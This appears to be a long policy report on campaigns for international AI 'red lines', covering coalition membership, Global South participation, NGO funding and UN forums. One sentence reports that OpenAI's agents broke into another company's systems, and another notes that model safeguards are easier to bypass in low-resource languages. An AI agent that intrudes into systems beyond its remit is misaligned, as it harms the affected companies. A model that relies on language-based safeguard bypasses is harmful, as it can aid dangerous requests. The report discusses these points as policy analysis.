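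The Global Call has so far kept AI company employees and the companies' critics on one list of signatories. PauseAI, which organises protests outside laboratories, signed it, as did Encode and The Midas Project, two groups that have clashed directly with OpenAI. In autumn 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had subpoenaed both groups during its lawsuit with Elon Musk to learn whether he was funding its critics. Both remain on the list with OpenAI's chief scientist. This probably works because some OpenAI employees have signed but the company itself has not. If OpenAI signed or paid for the campaign, several of the NGOs might leave.

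Tobacco control is a stricter model. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty obliges governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests, and health groups generally refuse to work with cigarette companies. AI campaigners cannot easily copy this because much of the evidence on frontier models is inside the companies, whereas doctors could study smokers without a manufacturer's help. As a compromise, campaigns can use company staff as witnesses but keep them out of the group that drafts the demand. Their employer's name should appear next to theirs, with a note that they sign for themselves.

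Campaigners can also press companies for commitments without inviting them into the coalition. In 1997, Human Rights Watch named 47 American companies that had made landmine parts and asked each to renounce the business, which 17 did. Campaigners could similarly ask AI companies to promise in writing to accept an outside inspector's decision to block one of their models.

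## Including Africa, Asia and Latin America

The companies that build frontier AI are American or Chinese, and most campaigners for limits on AI live in Europe or North America. Most of the governments that would vote on a limit at the UN are elsewhere. Campaigners can ask those governments to endorse a finished text or to help write it. Joint drafting takes longer and changes what the text demands.

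### Who is on the Global Call's list

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website profiles 65 people and lists 100 different organisations. The table below groups organisations by the country where they are based and people by the country of their main post. Former officials and people with posts in several countries appear under the country where they made their public career, so Maria Ressa appears under the Philippines although she also teaches in New York.

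| Region | People | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and North America | 51 (78%) | About 77, including one from New Zealand and several with no clear base |
| China | 4 (6%) | 4 |
| Rest of Asia, Africa and Latin America | 10 (15%) | About 19 |

Europe, the United States and Canada have about a seventh of the world's population but more than three quarters of the names. Including Israel and Türkiye in the bottom row also raises its total. Only three of the 65 people work in Africa: Gbenga Sesan, who runs the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative from Nigeria; Adetola Salau, an adviser to Nigeria's education minister; and Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa.

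The list is less diverse below the famous names. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* has about 227 more initial signatories, of whom only about 20 (9 per cent) belong in the bottom row. The organisers probably made more effort to diversify the names they meant to show first.

The organisations in the bottom row include Gambia Participates, which campaigns against corruption, and Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group. Others come from Bangladesh, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico, Nepal and Vietnam. The Global Center on AI Governance appears only as Adams's employer, so the campaign cannot claim its support, just as it cannot claim that of The Elders.

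Signing takes a few minutes and gives signatories no say in what the campaign does next. The website identifies three people as organisers, all of whom work for the Californian, French and American-founded organisations that started the Call. It does not name the people who drafted the letter or mention paying anyone in the global South to take part. Of the campaign's first six workshops, one was in Singapore and one in Delhi, but none was in Africa or Latin America.

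Some less famous signatories could be very useful. Eugenio Garcia, who signed after the launch, is tech ambassador at Brazil's foreign ministry. His signature does not commit Brazil to anything, but he is an obvious contact for organisers who want a Latin American government to sponsor a resolution.

### Why it matters in practice

The most obvious reason for campaigns to include these regions is their votes at the UN. The Group of 77 (G77), through which developing countries negotiate there, has 134 members, more than two thirds of the General Assembly. Most of the votes for the treaty banning nuclear weapons came from Africa, Asia and Latin America. A Nigerian NGO that joins a campaign does not commit Nigeria's vote, but unlike a non-profit in Paris, which probably wouldn't know, it may well know which official in Abuja writes the instructions for Nigeria's mission in New York.

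Inclusion also affects the campaign's legitimacy. Its best reply to a charge of protectionism would be that people from the countries concerned helped to write the text, but at present it can only say that some of them signed it.

Southern groups also know about failures that northern testers miss. At a meeting in Geneva in July 2026, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI explained that users can bypass a model's safeguards much more easily in languages with little training data, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). This matters even to campaigners who care only about catastrophe, because a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon in English may still help in another language, and a test in English would not show whether it does. The Global South Alliance (2026), a coalition of digital rights groups, wants developers to report failure rates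 by language and gender. Drafters could add reporting by language to any red line on behaviour with little political difficulty.

### What southern governments and scholars want

Countries in the Global South do not share a single position on AI. *The Differentiated Global South*, from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that these countries are "neither a monolithic bloc nor a passive rule-taker". Singapore has an AI safety institute, while many poorer countries have nobody whose job is to test AI models.

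Some of the firmest support for red lines comes from people with little power over AI companies. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global South Alliance coalition made agreed definitions of red lines a critical measure of success for the UN's first talks on AI governance. It also warned of "ethics dumping", in which companies try out experimental AI in countries with no rules against it. A joint statement with the Global Digital Justice Forum, published by the African policy group CIPESA (2026), calls for a global moratorium on selling or using systems such as remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons.

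The word "selling" is important because a ban on sales would also put a duty on the exporter and the exporter's government, and a country with a small regulator cannot examine every camera system it imports. A flat prohibition is also easier to apply than a risk assessment, which needs specialists.

Other governments fear that limits will stop them from catching up. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Türkiye's president, by contrast, urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. The South Centre, a Geneva organisation of developing countries, objects mainly to who sets the rules. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it told governments that "a handful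 of large economies alone" cannot settle them, and warned that poorer countries risk depending on foreign systems trained on their own national data.

The usual comparison is with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. It recognised five states as nuclear powers, and every other member gave up nuclear weapons. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament. All five still have their weapons. *Nuclear consensus remains elusive*, a commentary carried by Newswav, calls it "a very unequal treaty". Pakistan never joined and built its own bomb. On such resentment more broadly, an article in Tech Policy Press notes that not everyone has mourned the collapse of the present international order.

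Whether the comparison holds depends on the rule. A ban on systems that copy themselves without permission would apply to everyone, and would constrain American and Chinese developers first because they are closest to building them. Even a cap on the power of new models would give poorer countries time to catch up, just as Dario Amodei worries that China would catch up if others slowed down and it did not. Rules that treat countries differently would freeze the current order. Examples are licences reserved for trusted developers, controls on chip exports, and a national-security exemption that only a government with a frontier model could use. The number of African signatories does not answer Pakistan's objection, but a campaign can answer it fairly well by refusing such exemptions in its text.

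A third group of critics thinks the campaigns have chosen the wrong dangers. In February 2026, 49 people, most of them from Asian, African and Latin American organisations, met in Delhi under the title "Redlines to Baselines". *AI Governance from the South* (Shobhit S. and Sanjay, 2026), written for the Indian NGO IT for Change, reports the results. It argues that most red lines concern only how people use a finished system, and that the emphasis on AI safety directs attention to "technical and often speculative risks" and away from the people who label data and moderate content, and from the places that supply the minerals, water and electricity.

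Their evidence on labour includes the case of Meta, which faced lawsuits over working conditions for content moderators in Kenya, then moved the work to Ghana and kept similar practices. They also cite Syrian refugees in Lebanon who have no work permits and label data for low pay. During its G20 presidency, South Africa proposed including labour and mineral extraction in AI governance, but advanced economies objected and the proposals were weakened.

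Shobhit S. and Sanjay want "baselines", minimum conditions that every AI system must meet throughout its production, and they define a red line as the point where somebody breaches one. For example, nobody could deploy a system without verifiable disclosure of the labour conditions behind it, or rely on workers who see traumatic material without giving them enforceable safeguards. An inspector could check some of these conditions more easily than self-replication, because contracts, wages and exposure times leave records. Other baselines are far too broad to enforce as prohibitions, such as the one against "market structures that entrench concentration" of technology and capital, which describes the whole frontier industry.

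The charge of speculation was also easier to make in April, when the brief appeared, than after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July. But the complaint about priorities is still valid. None of the Global Call's ten examples protects data workers, although The Future Society, which helps manage the Call, co-organised the Delhi meeting. Paradigm Initiative and Digital Futures Lab signed the Call and also sent people to the meeting, so they evidently saw no need to choose between the two agendas.

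### Geneva, July 2026

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. On 8 July the Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology companies, NGOs, academics and investors, met there with partners including the UN human rights office and National Law University Delhi. Of the 180 attendees, 70 were from civil society, 39 from standards bodies and foundations, 24 from universities, 19 from governments, 17 from industry and 11 from think tanks. GNI says the session it ran itself had "strong global majority representation", a term for the peoples of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but it published no breakdown by region.

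Participants in a session on red lines that day wanted to derive them from international human rights law and the experience of affected communities. They argued that policymakers should act on harms that human rights groups have already documented rather than wait for scientific consensus. This conflicts with the Global Call's plan to leave definitions to scientists and diplomats. Documented harms are a good basis for a red line on surveillance, but there is no comparable record for loss of control, so a campaign that wants both lines will need both methods. Participants also thought that scale can make an otherwise acceptable activity objectionable, citing the construction of very large data centres. A prohibition on this would be very hard to write because someone would have to decide how many data centres are too many.

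A separate discussion group on safety proposed starting with a minimum set of prohibitions, such as one on child sexual exploitation material, and getting governments to sign within a year, according to Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). The group also wanted developers to be required to keep their systems controllable. Some members pointed out that Western countries dominate the network of AI safety institutes, which the Global Call's organisers suggest could help with verification.

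Five civil society coalitions, including the Global South Alliance, then agreed on a joint list, which appears in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They asked for bans or moratoria on:

- biometric mass surveillance
- social scoring that leads to harmful treatment
- manipulative or deceptive design
- AI that enables lethal force, or selects targets without meaningful human control
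- AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats

This list overlaps with many of the Global Call's examples, though it omits self-replication, shutdown and cyberattacks. A joint campaign could begin from the shared items without asking either side to give up its priorities. The shared item "AI systems that enable lethal force" needs careful wording, because it could include the software that plans an army's fuel deliveries.

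People were less satisfied with their participation in the UN talks. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports 163 national delegations and more than 3,000 participants, but several NGOs told the GNI meeting that they had no chance to engage. Some described the consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". Egriselda López, the Salvadoran ambassador who co-chaired the talks, acknowledged that indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were missing, partly because of language. The five coalitions asked for help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels.

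### Limits in exchange for access

G77 governments keep offering to accept rules on AI if richer countries help them use, build and govern it. In the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay told the Geneva talks that AI was "first and foremost, a development issue". It accepted principles such as human oversight, but only alongside support to put them into practice. In another statement, the G77 asked for technology transfer on preferential terms, finance, infrastructure and training, and argued that talks on oversight would not be meaningful without them.

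Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) bases the exchange on a principle from climate treaties, "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, all states share responsibility for a problem, but those that did more to cause it, or can better afford to solve it, carry more of the burden. The Kyoto Protocol set no binding targets for developing countries. A similar exemption would be disastrous for a red line on loss of control, because developers could move to an exempt country. The coalition's joint statement with the Global South Alliance instead uses the principle to argue that richer countries should pay for AI infrastructure in poorer ones. All countries could therefore accept the same prohibition while paying different amounts to make it work.

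The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gave developing countries ten extra years to meet the same eventual limits, and in 1990 its members agreed on a fund to pay those countries' extra costs. China and India, which had stayed out, joined within about two years.

AI is a harder case because the technology on offer can itself be dangerous. Plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in 1974, came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Powerful chips and downloadable models could likewise help a developer cross a red line. Testing laboratories, trained examiners and access to evaluation results carry much less of this risk, and would let more countries check whether others comply. But a testing laboratory may not appeal much to a minister who wants jobs and local companies.

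The call for control of frontier AI, published by the President of the Republic of Finland in September 2026, follows the pattern of exchanging limits for access but contains little of substance on either. Seven of its 20 countries are in Africa or Asia, including Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and none is in Latin America. Its limits go no further than mandatory testing. On access, the leaders want countries in all regions to have "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation" and promise to avoid widening the gap in AI's benefits, but they offer no money, computing power or technology transfer, and set no date. The call mentions the concerns of Presidents Ruto, Ramaphosa and Tokayev, who made no concessions in return.

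The declaration from the Delhi summit in February dealt with access and largely omitted limits on AI. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* reports that 86 countries endorsed it, including the United States and China, and attributes American support to its being voluntary. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has suggested a $3 billion fund for AI capacity in developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. If the fund were divided equally among the G77's members, each would get about $22 million, which might set up a decent testing institute but would cover little of the cost of training a frontier model.

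A campaign for red lines could combine penalties with benefits. Under the draft red line on self-replication, for example, states that refuse audits lose access to members' markets. The same text could offer states that accept audits funding for a national testing institute and a seat on the body that audits other states. Organisers would have to find governments willing to pay for this, and wealthy countries have been keener to endorse capacity-building than to fund it.

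### Token inclusion and what it costs to avoid

Outsiders can see some signs of token inclusion, such as when organisers show southern partners a text only once it is ready to sign, or put them on a panel but not on the committee that chose the subject. The best test is whether any sentence in the text is there because of them. The Global South Alliance lists many remedies, most of which require resources.

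| Sign | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Partners first see the text when somebody asks them to sign | Two or three of them join the drafting group and can block a sentence | Months of work, and new demands that may drive away other supporters |
| Nobody learns what happened to their comments | Organisers publish each proposal with a reply | Some staff time, and embarrassment if the reply is weak |
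| Invitations come without money or help with visas | Organisers pay for travel and start on visas months ahead | About $70,000 for 20 people, if each trip costs $3,500 |
| Meetings are in English and mostly in rich countries | Some take place in the regions, with interpreters | Higher costs, and fewer diplomats from the great powers |
| The same few organisations always attend | Organisers reserve places for new ones and allow for slow internet connections | Time to brief people who have not followed the talks |

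Visa refusals are an overlooked barrier to participation. Schengen countries, which include Switzerland, rejected more than four in ten visa applications from Nigerians in 2024, so some Nigerians invited to a campaign's events in Geneva may be unable to attend. In April 2026, three months before the Geneva talks, the G77 asked for travel support for governments, but small NGOs need it more.

Regional meetings avoid much of this problem and can produce votes. At a February 2023 meeting on autonomous weapons hosted by Costa Rica, more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a binding treaty. They acted together, before the great powers could lobby them one at a time. The Global Call has not had a similar meeting in Latin America or Africa, and one would probably help it more than another fifty signatures.

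Shared drafting is the most valuable remedy but also the most awkward. Groups such as IT for Change would want clauses on labour, data and the sharing of wealth. Trade unions would welcome the labour clauses, but American conservatives who signed a sentence about superintelligence would probably refuse to pay for computing centres abroad. One option is to keep the prohibition short enough for everybody to sign and put the support for poorer countries in a separate agreement. Southern partners have good reason to distrust that arrangement, because rich countries could sign the prohibition and neglect the support agreement. They could insist that the prohibition take effect only when the funding does, if they are willing to accept a delay.

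Finally, a southern organisation that shares the leadership needs paid staff, and its funding may come from the same sources as other organisations'. The Global Center on AI Governance lists the Gates Foundation, the Atlantic Council and Meta under its funded work. Meta paid for a study of AI in Africa. A campaign that chose the centre as a partner to show independence from northern donors and AI companies would have to explain the choice, although the funding does not discredit the centre's research.

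## Paying for a campaign and staying independent

The organisations behind the Global Call depend on donors too. In December 2025 CeSIA, one of the two that manage it, asked for money on Manifund, a website for funding projects directly. *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines* (2025), CeSIA's proposal, estimated that a year of diplomacy would cost about $400,000 and asked for at least $150,000 to cover the first half of 2026. The plan included two people to lead the work, two or three trips to UN offices in New York and Geneva, a workshop for AI companies' safety teams, an event at the Delhi summit and advice from professional UN lobbyists. The fundraiser had received no pledges when it had thirty days left.

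CeSIA must have found money elsewhere, because it was hiring three more people in May 2026, according to its *How to Prevent AI's 2008 Moment* (2026). The sum it wanted was small for the field. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, spent more than a hundred times as much in 2025.

### Where the money comes from

| Organisation | Size | Largest donor named |
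|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $45.4 million income in 2025 | Lightcone Foundation, $45.2 million |
| The Future Society | €2.0 million budget in 2023 | DALHAP Investments, €750,000 |
| CeSIA | $338,000 planned for its first year, from 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, $48,000 |
| CHAI | Part of the University of California, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy, $16.9 million in two grants, 2016 and 2021 |

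The first row comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*. The institute's executive director sits on the board of the Lightcone Foundation, a related non-profit. The institute did no fundraising, and its spending included $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million on marketing and communications.

The accounts do not identify the source of Lightcone's money. It most likely came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who donated another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu, to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile from a conservative watchdog, values the gift at $665.8 million. The institute sold the coins for about $500 million, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a news item from a cryptocurrency exchange.

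On its *Finances* page, the Future of Life Institute reports $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024 and explains that its endowment covered the rest of its spending. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which draws on tax filings, shows revenue of $21.3 million for the same year, about 250 times as much. Both figures can be right if most of the revenue came from a related foundation that the institute regards as its endowment, but anyone who checks only the institute's website could easily misjudge its income.

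LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* reproduces the group's entry in the European Union's lobby register, in which the group named its 2023 donors. DALHAP gave the most, followed by the Silicon Valley Community Foundation (€377,000), the Future of Life Institute (€365,000), the Laidir Foundation (€274,000) and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation (€155,000). These five donors provided about 96 per cent of the budget. The entry does not identify DALHAP's owner. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation mostly passes on money for wealthy clients, so readers can tell little from its name about who decided to fund the group.

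CeSIA's finances are harder to follow. It grew out of EffiSciences, a French student group. In 2024 it told potential donors on Manifund that it had raised $150,000, but did not say who had given it. Open Philanthropy had supported EffiSciences before CeSIA existed, including with a $205,000 grant for student programmes listed in Longterm Wiki's *EffiSciences*. According to Segerie's *CV* (2026), the European Commission funds ML4Good, a training programme that CeSIA's director founded and that also signed the Global Call.

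Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It now also advises more than twenty other philanthropists on AI risk. The other major funder is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where panels of advisers recommend grants. The fund's 2025 round totaled $34.3 million, of which about $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025).

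The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $97,000 for The Future Society in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and $336,000 in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Neither list includes PauseAI or ControlAI, a London group that lobbies legislators for a ban on superintelligence, but the fund publishes most, not all, of its recommendations. Both groups seem to matter more to small donors. One such donor, in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), put PauseAI's American branch among the top candidates and would have funded ControlAI with a larger budget, but judged that the Future of Life Institute did not need the money.

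### What the largest donor's share can and cannot show

To find how concentrated an organisation's funding is, divide the largest donor's gift by total income:

- Future of Life Institute, 2025: $45,197,838 ÷ $45,386,506 = 99.6 per cent
- The Future Society, 2023: €750,000 ÷ €1,990,992 = 37.7 per cent

The institute could not have continued as it was without Lightcone. But the two figures do not show that outsiders control it more than they control The Future Society. Lightcone is closely tied to the institute, and if its money came from Buterin's unconditional gift, paying the institute is much like moving savings between accounts. DALHAP, by contrast, may well be a separate donor that can decide not to renew.

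The gift's share also depends on whether it is measured against revenue or spending. The Future Society spent $1.2 million of its $2.2 million in revenue in 2023, according to ProPublica's *Future Society Inc*. DALHAP's gift of about $810,000 equalled about two thirds of that year's spending.

Intermediaries can also hide how much of a campaign's money comes from one donor. If the client behind the Silicon Valley foundation's gift also owned DALHAP, the largest donor's share would rise from 38 to 57 per cent. The register contains no evidence of this but does not rule it out.

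### Charges and replies

In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed much of the pressure for AI regulation on a few billionaires connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money can do the most good. The charge is partly right. Across its 2024 and 2025 rounds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended Tallinn's money for:

- both managers of the Global Call
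- the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety
- METR, which tests frontier models
- the AI Policy Institute, which runs opinion polls
- the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer

A minister could read an open letter, a scientists' statement, a test result, a poll and a news article without realising that one person had helped fund the organisations behind all five. The advisers who recommend the grants come from the same circles. In 2025, a panel of three recommended The Future Society's entire grant. One member was Zvi Mowshowitz, who later signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and another chose to stay anonymous.

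But the charge does not fit most of the signatories. Only about ten of the 100 organisations on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website appear in the fund's two lists. Groups such as Gambia Participates and Reporters Without Borders, whose director signed, had their own reasons to worry about AI, and a donor probably had little to offer Mary Robinson. The core of the movement is still narrow, and a campaign should admit this before a critic points it out.

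A second complaint is that some funders have invested in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Moskovitz also invested, and has reportedly moved his shares into a non-profit vehicle. In response to worries about corporate influence, the Future of Life Institute says it takes no money from big technology companies or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. That policy doesn't cover people who have made money by investing in such companies.

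Whether a financial stake in an AI company matters depends on what the campaign asks for. An expensive licensing system could benefit a shareholder in Anthropic, since smaller competitors might be unable to afford it. A ban on superintelligence would probably reduce the value of the shares. Critics should therefore check whether the campaign's demand would benefit the investor, instead of treating any investment as proof of bad faith.

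OpenAI's subpoenas to Encode and The Midas Project reflected a similar worry, that the groups were funded by Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company. Both groups denied this. OpenAI reportedly subpoenaed the Future of Life Institute as well, and Musk had paid for that institute's first research grants a decade earlier. The subpoenas came from a company in a private lawsuit, so they did not mean that any authority suspected wrongdoing. They still took up small organisations' time and left them with legal fees. Some of the funding information was already public, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund had listed grants to both Encode and The Midas Project in 2024.

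In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the US Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British-founded research group, should have registered as a foreign agent. An organisation in Paris that lobbies foreign governments should expect the same question and take legal advice before it opens an office or hires lobbyists abroad.

One objection is that Western money steers a global demand. Shobhit S. and Sanjay made a similar argument for IT for Change, although they complained about priorities rather than named donors. The grants give the objection some support. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $369,000 to the ILINA Program in Kenya and $336,000 to the Singapore AI Safety Hub, together about 2 per cent of the total. The fund can answer that it chooses among applicants, but a group in Lagos that works on surveillance would have little reason to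 apply to a fund set up mainly to prevent human extinction.

### Influence over the agenda and over conclusions

In almost every charity, donors influence the agenda by deciding which work gets staff, and this can be quite harmless. But a donor who influenced the conclusions, by changing what staff report once they have done the work, would make the organisation's evidence worthless.

The Future Society's funding and agenda both changed between 2019 and 2024. In 2019, it earned two thirds of its $469,000 revenue by selling services. By 2024, gifts made up 96 per cent of its $3.4 million revenue, according to ProPublica, and the organisation had decided to focus on advanced AI. The donors may have caused that change, or they may have given more to an organisation that already shared their concern. Either way, funding can determine which subjects get a campaign without anyone falsifying a finding.

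Buterin's case suggests that a donor can lose control over both the size of a gift and its use. According to BingX, Buterin had expected the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to raise between $10 million and $25 million from the coins he donated, and he now objects to its move from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reports that he also denies any part in the institute's policy decisions. He cannot withdraw the gift because it had no conditions.

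This is good evidence that the institute's largest donor does not direct it, but it is less reassuring about accountability. An organisation with a large endowment can ignore donors' good advice as well as their bad advice, and it has no members who could vote out the board.

### Money from governments and companies

Disarmament campaigns have often taken money from governments that were their allies. Canada and Norway helped pay for the landmine campaign while leading the treaty effort, and governments have financed its annual monitoring reports. Norway was an important funder of ICAN, the campaign against nuclear weapons, until a new government ended the support. ICAN kept going and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. Human Rights Watch has belonged to several of these coalitions but refuses government money.

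Government funding is more accountable than a billionaire's, because voters can find out about it and a parliament can stop it. A government that pays for a campaign also has a reason to attend the negotiations. But opponents can call the campaign that government's instrument, which would strengthen Kenneth Anderson's old complaint about the landmine NGOs. An AI campaign funded by France, for instance, would struggle to criticise France for demanding an exemption for its own military.

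Companies have far more to spend than CeSIA. Meta spent about $24 million lobbying the US federal government in 2024, on all subjects, not only AI. OpenAI spent $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million. In August 2025, investors and executives including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in early 2026.

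These sums make the charge that the movement is lavishly funded look one-sided, but some campaigners do have a lot of money. The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, nearly twice what Meta spent on lobbying in 2024, though more than half of the institute's spending went to other charities.

### A checklist for judging independence

A journalist, a diplomat or a possible signatory can ask any campaign five questions. The answers are most useful together, because an organisation can do well on one question and badly on another.

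1. Does it name its donors, with amounts and years? A list of logos is not enough, and neither is the name of an intermediary. The Centre for Future Generations, which signed the Global Call, goes further than most. CFG explains that its first backer, the Dreamery Foundation, has supported pro-climate and pro-European political parties. The Future Society's register entry for 2023 has names and amounts but leaves DALHAP unexplained. CeSIA could improve its position cheaply by publishing one table.

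2. How much comes from the largest donor, after combining donors that are related? Anything above a half deserves an explanation, though this is a rule of thumb and not a finding. A funder can help to reduce the share. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund promised some recipients money only if they raised more from others, partly to make them more independent.

3. Do donors sit on the board or choose the staff? Tallinn has been on the Future of Life Institute's board since its founding, and the institute openly names Tallinn as the exception to its rule that donors do not influence its positions. Payments to board members matter too. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute paid one member $333,185 in consulting fees and reported $470,826 in payroll costs for one member.

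4. Has it taken a position that could cost a donor money? The institute has published a condemnation of Anthropic, the company Tallinn helped to finance. If Tallinn still held shares, the investment had not bought the institute's silence. But Tallinn has long warned about AI and may have agreed with every word, so a harder test would be a position that Tallinn opposed in public.

5. Could it survive if the largest donor left? At the end of 2024 The Future Society had net assets of $3.6 million, enough for almost two years at that year's rate of spending. The Future of Life Institute ended 2025 with $4.3 million, which would last about a month, or less than three months if it stopped making grants. Its real security depends on how much Lightcone has and on who controls Lightcone's board.

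The Center for AI Safety, which signed the Global Call, has already faced the fifth question. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant* (2023), Open Philanthropy had given the centre more than $5 million, then made a last grant of $1.87 million to cover roughly a year of operations. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.1 million for the centre and $1.6 million for its political arm. The centre was still campaigning in 2026, but it had help from another donor who shared Open Philanthropy's fear of extinction. Its case therefore offers little evidence that such a group could raise money from donors who don't share that fear.

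## Choosing where to press the demand

CeSIA budgeted for two people and two or three trips to UN offices in its plan for a year of diplomacy. A campaign of that size cannot follow every international meeting on AI, so its organisers have to focus on the few they think might produce a decision. All 193 member states can vote on a General Assembly resolution, but it would not bind them. The American and Chinese presidents could settle a lot between themselves, but campaigners will not be present at their talks.

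### The forums compared

| Forum | Members | How it decides | NGO access | Legal force | Speed | US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | 193 states | Majority vote, or two thirds on important questions | Lobbying of missions, no seat | Recommendations, but can open treaty talks | Votes every autumn | Both vote |
| Security Council | 15 states | Nine votes and no veto | Invited speakers only | Can bind every UN member | Days to months if the five permanent members agree | Both have a veto |
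| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Broad agreement among members | Informal | None | Yearly report, briefs in between | Two members from each |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies, NGOs and academics | Discussion, then a summary by the co-chairs | Can apply to speak | None | Two days a year | Open to both |
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Each government endorses the text or does not | Up to the host | None | About once a year | Both endorsed the Delhi declaration |
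| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Consensus | An official civil society group, without a vote | Political commitments | Yearly summit | US only |
| Coalition of willing states | Those who join | Members choose | Often close | Binding on members if they sign a treaty | Fourteen months for landmines | Probably neither |
| US–China talks | Two governments | Both must agree | None, except through unofficial talks | Usually political | No timetable | Both |

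The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, but the Council has once made law for the whole world on a comparable danger. In April 2004, only seven months after President Bush asked for it, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. It passed because none of the permanent members had to give anything up. Dario Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons might well pass for the same reason, but a limit on what American and Chinese developers may build almost certainly would not.

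The AI summits have moved away from limits. At Bletchley in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and in Seoul governments discussed thresholds. The main text in Paris in 2025 was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even that. The Delhi summit was mostly about access. Switzerland, which hosts the next summit in 2027, could change direction again, so a campaign should be talking to Swiss officials now, before the invitations go out.

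The G7 did more than its reputation suggests. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the G7's 2026 commitments included safety by design for children and coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The members, joined by India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt, also discussed supply chains and sharing information on incidents. The measures on abuse material are probably the closest any of these forums came in 2026 to adopting one of the Global Call's examples, but they don't apply to China.

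### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created both bodies in a single resolution, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' page *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Global Call launched less than a month later. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Baerbock (2025) promised that the Dialogue would give "every country, large and small," a voice. The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, which the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on governing AI.

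In February 2026, the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The members serve in a personal capacity. In its preliminary report, the Panel (2026) concluded that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they decide but may get it only when it is too late. Campaigners make a similar argument for acting early. However, the executive summary recommends no prohibition, and the Panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

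A campaign can work with that mandate. The Panel cannot tell states to ban self-replication, but it could report how reliably an examiner can detect an attempt, which drafters need to know before they write a verifiable rule. Campaigns will have opportunities to ask for this. The United Nations (2026) has announced a first comprehensive report for 2027, and the Panel may update the Assembly up to twice a year, according to a United Nations transcript of one such meeting.

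Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chair the Panel, both signed the Global Call. They hardly need persuading that red lines matter, but opponents could cite their signatures to dismiss a brief on the subject as campaign material. Organisers would do better to take the request to members who have not signed.

The Dialogue has less to offer. Its mandate, quoted in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, is to discuss cooperation, share best practices and hold open discussions, which falls short of negotiating. It also covers civilian but not military AI, which rules out two of the Global Call's ten examples, nuclear launch decisions and autonomous weapons. Guterres complained at the opening that AI "does not respect that line", according to UNOG Newsroom's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

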